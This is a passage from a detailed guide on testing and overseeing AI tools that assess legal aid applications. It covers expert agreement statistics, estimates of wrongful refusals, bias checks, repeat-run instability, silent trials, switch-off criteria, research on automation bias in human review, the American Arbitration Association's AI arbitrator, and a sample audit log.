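Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on US case law, reproduces a widely used scale from 1977 that calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and gives 0.70 as a common minimum for legal studies. These two experts fall just short of that minimum. Their score is still higher than that of the three legal experts in *LEXam* (2025), who graded 50 answers to law exam questions and reached 0.49 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. *LEXam* calls 0.49 "substantial", but the 1977 scale calls it "moderate".

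Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether steps of legal reasoning were present and agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.14. Almost every answer was "yes", so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. A body that refuses only 3% of applicants would have the same problem if its reference set were a random sample. It should add extra refusals to the set and publish the whole table alongside the kappa.

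### Settling disagreements, and the limit they set

A senior lawyer should read both experts' reasons on the 30 disputed files, without knowing who wrote which. The lawyer can correct slips, such as a missed date, and clarify any criterion that caused a dispute, such as "risk of eviction". Files still in dispute after that should be marked in the reference set as ones for a person to decide.

Disagreement between experts limits how well any tool can score. When two experts agree on 85% of files, the tool will contradict one of them on each of the other 15%, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 92.5% (85% plus half of 15%). A supplier that reports 98% on similar files probably tested against one person's answers or left out the difficult cases.

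Testing against the senior lawyer's settled answers removes this ceiling, but the score on the disputed files depends on who settled them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which the same AI grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. A body should therefore decide what counts as a correct answer before the test and report the score on disputed files separately.

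### A separate target for wrongful refusals

The body can now test the tool on the files that were not used to develop it. As in the Missouri test, an overall score can hide wrongful refusals. Two tools could each get 190 of 200 files right, even though one makes eight wrongful refusals and the other only one. The body therefore needs a separate target for wrongful refusals, and should write it down before anyone sees the results and has a reason to defend the tool.

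Suppose the target is that no more than 1% of refusals are wrong, and experts check 300 refusals chosen at random and find no mistakes. If 1% of all refusals were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 people wrongly refused in every 10,000 refusals.

| Refusals checked, with no mistakes found | Highest likely rate (95% confidence) | People per 10,000 refusals |
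|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

Dividing three by the number of files checked is a quick way to get these figures. If the experts find one mistake in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that they notice every mistake. If they notice only four in five, finding none in 300 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.25%.

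### Checking more refusals than acceptances

If a tool assesses 8,000 applications and recommends refusing 2,000, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 100 refusals. Checking 300 refusals and 100 acceptances would be better.

The body must then weight the results. Suppose the experts find six mistakes in the 300 refusals (2%) and eight in the 100 acceptances (8%). Adding these up gives 14 in 400, or 3.5%, which is too low because acceptances are underrepresented in the sample. Applying each rate to all the files in its group gives about 40 wrongful refusals and 480 wrongful acceptances, an overall error rate of 6.5%.

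The body should also say what its refusal rate is a percentage of. Those 40 people are 2% of the refusals but 0.7% of the applicants who qualify, and a supplier will prefer the second figure.

The experts can check a larger share of the refusals that were close to the threshold or had a deadline. They should still check some clear refusals, because a tool that applies a rule incorrectly may be wrong even in cases that look clear.

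### A Canadian example

Having a language model read thousands of files is cheaper than checking them by hand. Rehaag (2026) used this method in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* to study whom a new Canadian law affects. Since March, people who claim asylum more than a year after first entering Canada no longer get a tribunal hearing. The model read 32,462 published decisions and recorded whether each claim was late, whether it succeeded, and whether it involved gender or sexual orientation.

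He used Qwen3.5, a fairly small model that anyone can download. To check it, he had Claude Fable 5, then the strongest public model, answer the same questions about 600 randomly chosen decisions. He used 300 of these to refine the smaller model's instructions and held back the other 300. Then he read another 100 decisions himself and checked whether each of the smaller model's answers was a reasonable reading.

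| Question | Agreement between the models | Answers Rehaag found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a review of a refugee decision? (court cases only) | 100% | 41 of 41 |
| Was the claim late, on time or unclear? | 90.6% | 84 of 84 |
| Did the claimant succeed? | 99.8% | 84 of 84 |
| Did it involve gender or sexual orientation? | 96.4% | 83 of 84 |

The overall figures were good, but the smaller model found only 37 of the 46 late claims that the stronger model identified. It labelled most of the other nine "unclear", which would be fairly harmless in legal aid if every unclear case went to a caseworker.

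Late claims were also rare, with only eight among the 100 decisions, so Rehaag read 25 more decisions that the model had marked as late and agreed with the model on 24. In total, the model was right in 32 of 33 cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 84% to 99.9%.

His most useful check was on decisions that the study had left out. A keyword filter had chosen which court cases the model would read, and he found one that belonged in the study among 50 that the filter had excluded. Follow-up checks suggested that the filter was missing 5% to 7% of the relevant court cases, so he widened it. A legal aid body should also check enquiries that a web form or phone menu turns away before they reach the tool.

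Rehaag acknowledges that he was the only reviewer, knew what the study expected to find, and accepted any defensible answer. In 11 decisions, he would have said "unclear" where the model said "on time". If he had counted those as errors, the score for timing would have been 73 of 84, or 87%. The comparison between models shows that the small one can replace the large one, but both could make the same mistake. A body could use this method to find refusals worth reviewing, but it would still need two human experts to estimate how many are wrong.

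### Testing for unequal treatment

Sargeant describes a 2021 study of a tool that Justice Connect, an Australian charity, uses to route requests for free legal help. Its F1 score was 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. The type of legal problem did not explain the gap, because the tool scored 0.91 overall and 0.57 for older people in its best category, employees and volunteers. She found no UK justice study that reported results by group, and the Home Office's asylum pilots were too small to test for bias.

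The body should compare error rates as well as refusal rates, since two groups may have different problems and so qualify at different rates. A study of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions found that several statistical tests of fairness contradicted one another, and concluded that such tests cannot separate bias from legitimate legal reasons. Experts' answers help because they show which refusals were wrong. Suppose experts confirm that 500 applicants qualify, 100 of them disabled, and that the tool would refuse seven of the disabled applicants (7%) and eight of the other 400 (2%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the body should read the files of all 15 applicants.

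Measuring the mistake rate for a small group requires checking extra files from that group. If only 30 of the 300 checked refusals involve disabled applicants and none of those 30 contains a mistake, the true rate for disabled applicants could still be nearly 10%.

A second test is to change one detail in a file and run the tool on it again, as researchers did with the parents' names in the Czech custody example. The detail must be one that should not affect the assessment. A tenant's age would be unsuitable in a heating case, for example, because changing it from 35 to 85 should affect the result. This test takes little effort and needs no data on applicants' backgrounds, but it will miss a tool that does badly with statements given through an interpreter, because changing a name leaves the wording of the statement the same. Neither test covers people who never apply.

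### Repeat runs and changed wording

Language models can give different answers about the same case file. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* tested three models on 500 questions, asking each model every question 20 times. The answer changed at least once on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions, depending on the model. These models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

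A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. This suggests, though the evidence is fairly weak, that an unstable answer marks a close case, which should go to a person. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated, but most of the instability came from the individual model rather than the question.

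Rewording a question can change the model's answer more often than rerunning it unchanged. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models with nine versions of each question about whether something was covered, and GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine for only five items. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of rewording with how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. For example, if the recommendation changes in four of 100 files when staff rerun them unchanged, and in 11 when they rerun them reworded, rewording accounts for about seven. Across 25 models that graded text, rewording had the worst effect when the models had to place an answer on a scale. A body should therefore test merits bands and impact scores with particular care.

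One safeguard is to run each file three times and recommend refusal only if all three runs do. If each run has a 30% chance of recommending refusal, the chance that all three do is under 3%. This protects people from random variation between runs, but not from a mistake that the tool makes every time.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool assesses live applications while caseworkers decide them as usual. The caseworkers don't see the tool's output, so their decisions are still independent evidence. The trial also tests the tool on live files, which are messier than closed ones, with photographs of letters, missing pages and problems that did not exist last year.

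The trial should last until there are enough refusals to check. If a charity gets 500 applications a month and the tool would refuse 150 of them, collecting 300 refusals will take two months. An expert then reads every file the tool would refuse, every file only the caseworker would refuse, and a sample of those both would accept. The expert should see both answers without knowing which came from the tool.

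Checking 300 refusals at 20 minutes a file takes 100 hours. Sargeant reports that Alaska's courts planned to test a chatbot about wills and estates on 91 questions, but cut the list to 16 because the human review was too much work. A body that does not have the resources to check a tool's refusals should not let the tool recommend refusing cases.

A silent trial also raises an ethical problem. If the tool flags an eviction hearing two days away that the caseworker has overlooked, the charity cannot ignore it for the sake of the experiment. Someone outside the team should receive urgent alerts, act on them, and record which files they touched.

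A silent trial cannot show how caseworkers will behave once they see the recommendations, so the next step can be a randomised comparison. Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, tested Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for its advisers, by randomly sending each adviser's question either to Caddy or to a supervisor. By the time of Sargeant's review, only selected results were public, although six offices were already using Caddy.

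### Monitoring after launch

A good test result can go out of date even if the body changes nothing. Suppliers replace models, sometimes with little notice, and a new version may be better at most tasks but worse at one that matters. Sargeant therefore warns that a one-off test does not guarantee later performance. A downloadable model such as the one Rehaag used avoids surprise updates, but the law and the applicants will still change.

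The body should rerun part of its reference set every month and before any change to the model, the instructions or the criteria. It should also add recent files, because staff who keep adjusting the tool until it passes the same 200 files will end up with a tool that works well on those files but not necessarily on others. When the law changes, the experts must reassess the affected files before the tool is tested on them again, or its correct answers will be marked as errors.

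A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in the tool. Suppose the tool refuses 20% of housing cases and 40% of debt cases. If debt grows from 25% to 55% of applications and housing makes up the rest, the overall refusal rate will rise from 25% to 31%, even though the tool treats each case as before. Staff should therefore track the refusal rate separately for each type of problem.

Successful appeals are useful evidence because each one is a confirmed mistake with an explanation of what went wrong. But they show only the minimum number of mistakes. If 200 of 10,000 refused applicants appeal and 40 win, at least 0.4% of refusals were wrong. If random checks put the rate at 2%, about 200 people were wrongly refused, and about 160 of them did not win an appeal. A fall in appeals may only mean that the refusal letter has become harder to understand. The body should use appeals to learn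 what kinds of mistakes the tool makes and random checks to estimate how often it makes them.

### When to switch the tool off

Before launch, the body should agree on the conditions for switching the tool off and name someone who can do it the same day without asking the supplier or the project's sponsor. The table gives an example for a charity with a 1% target that checks 300 refusals a month.

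| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven or more of the 300 refusals are wrong | Stop all refusal recommendations |
| A wrongful refusal makes someone miss a deadline | Stop refusals under that criterion and reread the recent ones |
| The law behind a criterion changes | Caseworkers apply that criterion until the updated tool passes a test |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Switch off until the new version passes the reference set |
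| One group's error rate is clearly higher | Caseworkers assess that group's cases without the tool |
| Nobody does the monthly check | Switch off until someone does |

If the true rate is 1%, the charity should expect about three mistakes in 300, and chance would produce seven or more only about once in 30 months. The same limit would catch a true rate of 3% in roughly four months out of five, but a rate of 2% in only two months out of five, so staff should also look at the total over several months. The last row is strict because regular checks can easily lapse while the tool stays in use, as happened with Insight.

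Switching the tool off can also do harm. If caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 3% and the tool's rate has risen from 1% to 2%, removing it could leave more people without help and lengthen the queue. It is often better to withdraw only the tool's refusal recommendations. To choose sensibly, the charity needs to know how its caseworkers perform without the tool. It can find out by having them decide some files unaided every month, which also keeps them in practice for when the tool is off.

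## Making the human decision a real one

A tool can do well in every test and still lead to bad decisions if caseworkers approve its mistakes or reject its good advice. Most bodies that use AI tools on legal cases promise that a person will make the final decision, so they need to know whether that person can tell when the tool is wrong.

### What final responsibility requires

To be responsible for a decision, a caseworker needs the authority to depart from the AI's recommendation, access to the source material, competence, enough time, and freedom to disagree without penalty.

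Authority means she can accept a tenant without asking a manager first, even if the tool would refuse them. The source material is the landlord's letter and the tenant's own messages. A summary is not enough, because someone who reads only the summary won't notice if it leaves out the mould.

A second AI tool cannot do this checking for her. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for faulty citations in legal briefs. The most any system found was 83%, and that system flagged more correct citations than faulty ones. The systems were good at spotting nonexistent cases but poor at spotting real cases that the brief had misrepresented.

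A caseworker is competent to review a recommendation if she could have assessed the file without the tool. She also needs enough time to read the file. If each file takes 20 minutes, 40 files take more than 13 hours, so a manager who expects her to review 40 a day is in effect telling her to approve many recommendations without reading the files.

Penalties for disagreeing with the tool are often unintended. A daily target for closed cases penalises disagreement if overriding the tool takes longer. A manager also penalises disagreement by asking about lost cases only when the caseworker accepted them against the tool's advice, and never asking about refusals that followed its advice.

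A body that meets these conditions has done much of what is needed for "meaningful" human involvement under UK data protection law. But a caseworker who has all five can still miss the tool's mistakes.

### The case against relying on human review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that all of them assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, which most research contradicts.

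One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead a caseworker to overlook a court date because the tool did not flag it, or to accept its statement that a landlord had no notice when the tenant's text giving notice is in the file. Training and explicit instructions to check the tool do not eliminate this bias. Green cites a study in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

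Checking the tool's assessments is also hard. An organisation usually adopts a tool because it expects the tool to be more accurate than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the tool's errors.

Green's second objection is that human review gives false comfort and shifts the blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In legal aid, a caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal after five minutes with the file is closest to the mistake, but the manager who allowed only five minutes is more responsible for it.

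He proposes that before using a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human review works, and get public approval. He accepts that better-designed review might help but calls this an open question. His evidence also predates chatbots, so newer trials matter.

### What trials have found

#### A judge with a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The team included Kosuke Imai, who is also working on the triage scores. At these hearings a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or requires a cash deposit. A scoring system used the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they would miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation.

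The researchers calculated a recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge departed from about a quarter of the recommendations shown, but this may not reflect vigorous independent review, because the judge's decisions also differed from 30% of the hidden recommendations. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

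The tool did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well after release, or released someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Used alone, the tool would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. This partly answers Green, because the judge did better alone than the tool did and mostly kept to her or his own view. However, the researchers found no clear sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

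The results are interim and, as the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports, cover a single judge, but they fit the wider research. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews studies of bail and sentencing and finds that AI aids have had modest effects at most. When a tool does change decisions, people may still apply it unevenly. In a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, judges who used risk scores imposed much less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders (Tulane University, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*).

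#### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Legal aid caseworkers have more in common with the participants in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US benefit with complicated rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

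The control group got 49% right. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76%. Those with the worst, which were 53% to 73% accurate, got 57%.

These averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The next table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
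|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion added 10 points and a wrong one took away 45. At those rates, a chatbot helps on easy questions only if it is right more than four times in five, compared with about one time in six on hard questions. The four-in-five figure is rough because there were only four easy questions, but the difference is large enough to matter. A body should be most careful about showing recommendations in the cases its caseworkers already handle well.

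The caseworkers could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed its suggestions about as often whatever its quality. Even when the chatbot was always right, they ignored enough of its advice that they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

The test was artificial, since the caseworkers could not look anything up and no client was waiting. But more than a third failed a check on whether they were reading carefully, and caseworkers in a busy office may be similarly inattentive.

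Doctors seem to do somewhat better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. Changes from wrong to right answers outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one.

#### Adjudicators with a drafting tool

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for adjudicators of unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When someone claims after leaving a job, an adjudicator often has to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The tool suggests topics and drafts the questions, but it does not recommend an outcome.

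Eight adjudicators wrote 788 drafts on 200 past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others, in a randomised order. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing which ones the adjudicators had written with the tool.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, though all eight adjudicators called it useful and half thought it saved time. The reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. On complex claims, editing took up the time the adjudicators had saved.

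A comparison with old records would have been misleading. The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions in 54% of comparisons, and the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool in the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been better than average, taken more care because they were in a trial, or benefited from having no backlog. A body that compares this year's decisions with last year's could credit its tool with an improvement that had another cause.

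The tool seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', and with the tool the gap disappeared. Two people are too few to prove much, but a body could reasonably try such a tool with new staff first.

### Why an override rate is not enough

A body may need to count its overrides to show that its caseworkers really decide. But that number doesn't reveal whether they decide well.

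Suppose a tool makes recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The caseworkers who review them correct 30 of the errors but also overturn 18 sound recommendations, which leaves 100 − 30 + 18 = 88 errors. They overrode the tool in 48 cases, or 4.8% of the time. Two other teams could have the same override rate with very different results.

| Team | Errors caught | Sound recommendations overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
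|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 4.8% | 88 |
| B | 46 | 2 | 4.8% | 56 |
| C | 10 | 38 | 4.8% | 128 |

Team C leaves more errors than the tool would have made alone. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell team C from team B.

Neither a high nor a low override rate is better in itself. A team that never overrides a tool with two errors in 1,000 cases does little harm, but never overriding a tool with 100 errors in 1,000 would be negligent. The bail trial adds a complication, because a high rate may only mean that the reviewer and the tool would have disagreed anyway.

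The total number of errors can also fall while some people suffer more of them. Suppose that 40 of the tool's 100 errors are wrongful refusals and 60 are wrongful acceptances. Team A catches five of the wrongful refusals and 25 of the wrongful acceptances, but the 18 sound recommendations it overturns were all to accept the case. Wrongful refusals rise from 40 to 53, even though the total falls to 88.

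Review also becomes less useful as the tool improves. Team A catches 30% of errors and overturns 2% of sound recommendations. If a new version of the tool made only 50 errors, Team A would catch 15 and introduce 19, leaving 54. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the tool's error rate falls below about 6%. The body could change how caseworkers review cases, or concentrate their time on proposed refusals and cases with disputed facts.

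To find out which team its caseworkers resemble, a body needs experts to assess a sample of reviewed cases, including those where the caseworker agreed with the tool. It can then count the errors caseworkers caught and the sound recommendations they overturned, separately for refusals and acceptances. At 15 minutes a case, team A spent 250 hours to remove 12 errors, or about 21 hours per error, while team B spent less than six hours per error.

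### Designing a better review

An organisation can change what caseworkers see, when they see it, and what they have to do to agree with the AI. It should test each change with its own staff, ideally by randomly assigning applicants to the old and new designs. *Better Together?* (2025), a trial of risk scores in child protection, randomised whole households so that every child in a home was in the same group. A charity could also randomise by household, so that a tenant who applies twice stays in the same group.

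#### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In this design, the caseworker reads the file and records her own answer before seeing the tool's recommendation. She can then change her answer, but must record why. Green cites studies in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm. The body also learns how often caseworkers disagree with the tool before it can influence them. The bail trial measured this with hidden recommendations.

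Deciding first may also help caseworkers admit that they don't know. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 1% to only 7%, though they also overrode the advice more often and became more accurate. A caseworker who sees "58%" on the screen may stop considering whether the case is "unclear" and needs more investigation.

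The drawback is that the caseworker does the whole assessment herself, so the tool saves little time. A body could use this design only for proposed refusals, but it would have to mix in plenty of proposed acceptances. Otherwise she could infer from being asked to decide first that the tool had recommended refusal.

#### Showing evidence without a score

The tool can show the passages that bear on a criterion and leave out its own conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts, using items on which the AI model was unsure. When people saw only the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the AI's own verdict was right. On items where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. No other kind of help in the study improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing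 it when the AI was wrong.

The tool could also show two possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right. When the first choice was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. For a merits assessment, the tool might show "good or moderate" with the evidence for each.

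Neither study involved legal files. Evidence can also mislead if the tool selects only passages that favour one side, so each passage should link to the full document, and the tool should look for evidence both that the case meets each criterion and that it doesn't. Persuasive explanations are riskier than evidence. Green cites research in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

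#### Requiring reasons for agreement

Many systems require an explanation only when a person disagrees. One example is the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. The Home Office describes it, in a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, as part of a programme of business rules that recommend what immigration action officials should consider next. According to training material that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but only had to click a button to accept one.

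Suppose explaining a rejection takes five minutes and clicking to accept takes a few seconds. An official who rejects 15 of 60 recommendations then spends about an hour and a quarter longer than one who accepts them all. The form therefore gives officials an incentive to agree, even if nobody tells them to. This does not prove that officials approved bad recommendations because of the incentive. To establish that, the Home Office would have to compare this form with one that has the same requirements for accepting and rejecting.

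The body should keep asking caseworkers to explain overrides, since the explanations help developers find the tool's mistakes, but it should ask for the same effort when caseworkers agree with the tool. One sentence that names the deciding fact and the document that supports it is enough, such as "Refuse: the engineer's report of 9 November shows that the boiler works." The form should not fill in this sentence from the tool's own reasons, or caseworkers will approve it along with the recommendation.

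The same principle applies to supervisors. Green notes that some agencies require a supervisor to approve every override. If a body does this, its supervisors should also check a random sample of the decisions that agree with the AI.

#### Planting known errors

A legal aid body can test its reviewers by mixing closed files, on which experts have settled the answer, with live work. Staff attach a wrong recommendation to some of the closed files and a correct one to the others. Airports sometimes test security staff in a similar way, using software to add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag.

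If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Combining results from several months would narrow that range. The files with correct recommendations show how often reviewers overturn sound advice. Without them, a team that rejected every recommendation would score 100%, because it would catch all 20 errors.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a missed exception or a misread date. Caseworkers should know that the body plants them, and managers should use the results to improve the form or reduce the workload. If managers use them to rank individuals, caseworkers may start overriding the tool more often to be safe. Someone also has to make sure that no letter about a planted file reaches a real applicant.

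#### A second review of refusals

The earlier tool recommended refusing 420 people, 60 of them wrongly. If caseworkers catch only 30% of those mistakes, as team A did, 42 people are wrongly refused help. A second caseworker could review each refusal before the letter goes out.

After the first review corrects 18 of the refusals, 402 remain. Reading each for 20 minutes takes 134 hours. If the second caseworker catches half of the 42 remaining mistakes, 21 more people get help, which works out to about six hours of reading per person. That is probably worthwhile when tenants are facing eviction.

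This depends on the second caseworker forming her own view. If she can see that the tool recommended rejection and a colleague rejected the case, she may well agree with them. She should get the file without either answer, mixed in with files from some accepted cases. There appears to be no published trial of this design or of planted errors in legal aid, so a body that adopts either should measure whether it works.

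### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is normally binding. The American Arbitration Association, which runs such cases, announced an AI arbitrator in September 2025. It opened the service that November, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The service accepts only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses.

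National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process:

1. Both parties agree to use the AI arbitrator. If either declines, the case goes to an arbitrator in the ordinary way.
2. The party making the claim uploads its documents and legal authorities, the AI drafts descriptions of them that the party can edit, and the other party responds.
3. The AI lists possible conflicts of interest for the parties to check. The association then assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party can object.
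4. The AI summarises the case, and both parties check the summary and comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then confirms the structure that the AI should use for its legal analysis.
6. The AI analyses the case and drafts an award.
7. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, changes them if necessary, and finalises the award.

The association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) adds that the arbitrators have special training in the tool and that the person who issues the award is responsible for it.

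The parties' check on the summary is the best feature of this design. A builder knows when she delivered the steel and will notice a wrong date that an arbitrator could easily miss. The parties also check the summary before the AI proposes a winner, so both sides still have a reason to correct the facts rather than argue about the result. A legal charity could copy this step, though a tenant without a lawyer will need more help than a construction company.

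The final step is weaker because the arbitrator sees a complete draft award, and the published descriptions do not mention any requirement to record a view beforehand. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er says the arbitrator's task shifts from deciding the case afresh to assessing a machine's reasoning. He wants arbitrators to actively edit the draft rather than passively endorse it. The association could encourage this by asking them to write a short provisional decision after step 5. It could also publish how often arbitrators change the outcome and how often those changes are right.

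#### The savings and the missing awards

The association says early tests suggest savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, compared with ordinary documents-only construction arbitrations. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association has also said a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a larger time saving of 40% to 50%.

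These figures did not come from finished cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, four months after it opened. Both parties must agree to use it, which is an obstacle because a company that expects to lose has little reason to help the other side win sooner. Requiring consent is still worth the delay because it lets people refuse an experiment on their own dispute, the kind of choice that applicants for legal aid usually don't have.

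No reliable public report of a first award has appeared since then. In March the association announced an extension of the technology, the Resolution Simulator, which one party can use alone to get a non-binding simulated decision. Dechert said the simulator would become available in June and the AI arbitrator would expand to other kinds of dispute later in the year.

The simulator is close to a merit assessment, because a company can use it to decide whether a claim is worth bringing. However, it works from one side's submissions, so a builder who leaves out the customer's complaints may get an encouraging result.

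In September, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a group of arbitrators and mediators to work on AI issues. Its chief executive, who had promoted the AI arbitrator as a way to improve access to justice, was due to step down on 2 October, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

#### What a signature is worth

A body cannot use applicants' confidence in its process as evidence that its caseworkers are checking the AI's recommendations. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. People considered the algorithm less fair than a human judge. Giving a human the final say removed that gap overall, even when the human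 barely scrutinised the recommendation.

Courts may be harder to satisfy. In the US case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked a court to consider whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. It also asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance when the award contains no obvious AI mistakes, such as invented cases. Detection would be much easier if the arbitrator had written down a provisional decision before opening the AI's draft.

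## Recording decisions, giving reasons and allowing challenge

An arbitrator's provisional decision, like everything else that leads to an acceptance or a refusal, is useful as evidence only if someone keeps it and notes the time. An audit log is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct how a body reached a particular decision. Without one, a charity that loses a challenge cannot tell whether the tool misread a document, the caseworker never opened it, or the criterion was wrong.

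### One case in the log

Suppose a tenant applies to the housing charity late on 12 November 2026. Her landlord's engineer repaired the boiler on 9 November, but it failed again the next day. The table shows what the log might contain by the morning of 13 November.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Application | Case H-2611, received 12 November 2026, 23:04 |
| Input | Tenant's account, tenancy agreement, texts to the agent, engineer's report of 9 November, video of 11 November (the tool could not read the video) |
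| Versions | Heating criteria, version 2; instructions to the model, version 14; the model's exact release and settings |
| 1. Landlord must maintain the heating | Met: "The Landlord shall keep the boiler in repair" (agreement, clause 9) |
| 2. Heating not in proper working order | Not met: "Boiler tested and working normally" (engineer's report, page 2) |
| 3. Landlord knows | Met: "boiler's dead, no heating since last night" (text, 3 November) |
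| 4. Reasonable time has passed | Unknown: depends on criterion 2 |
| 5. Serious risk of harm | For a caseworker: "my son is three and has asthma" (account, line 9) |
| Recommendation | Refuse, because criterion 2 is not met (three runs out of three) |
| What the reviewer opened | 13 November: account 09:41, engineer's report 09:44, video 09:47. Did not open the tenancy agreement |
| Provisional view | Accept, 09:52. Recommendation displayed 09:53 |
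| Further enquiries | Phone call, 10:05: boiler failed again on 10 November; tenant rang the agent that day |
| Decision and reasons | Accept, 10:20, caseworker 17. "The video shows the boiler off and the bedroom at 13°C, two days after the engineer's visit. The agent has known for three days. The child has asthma." |

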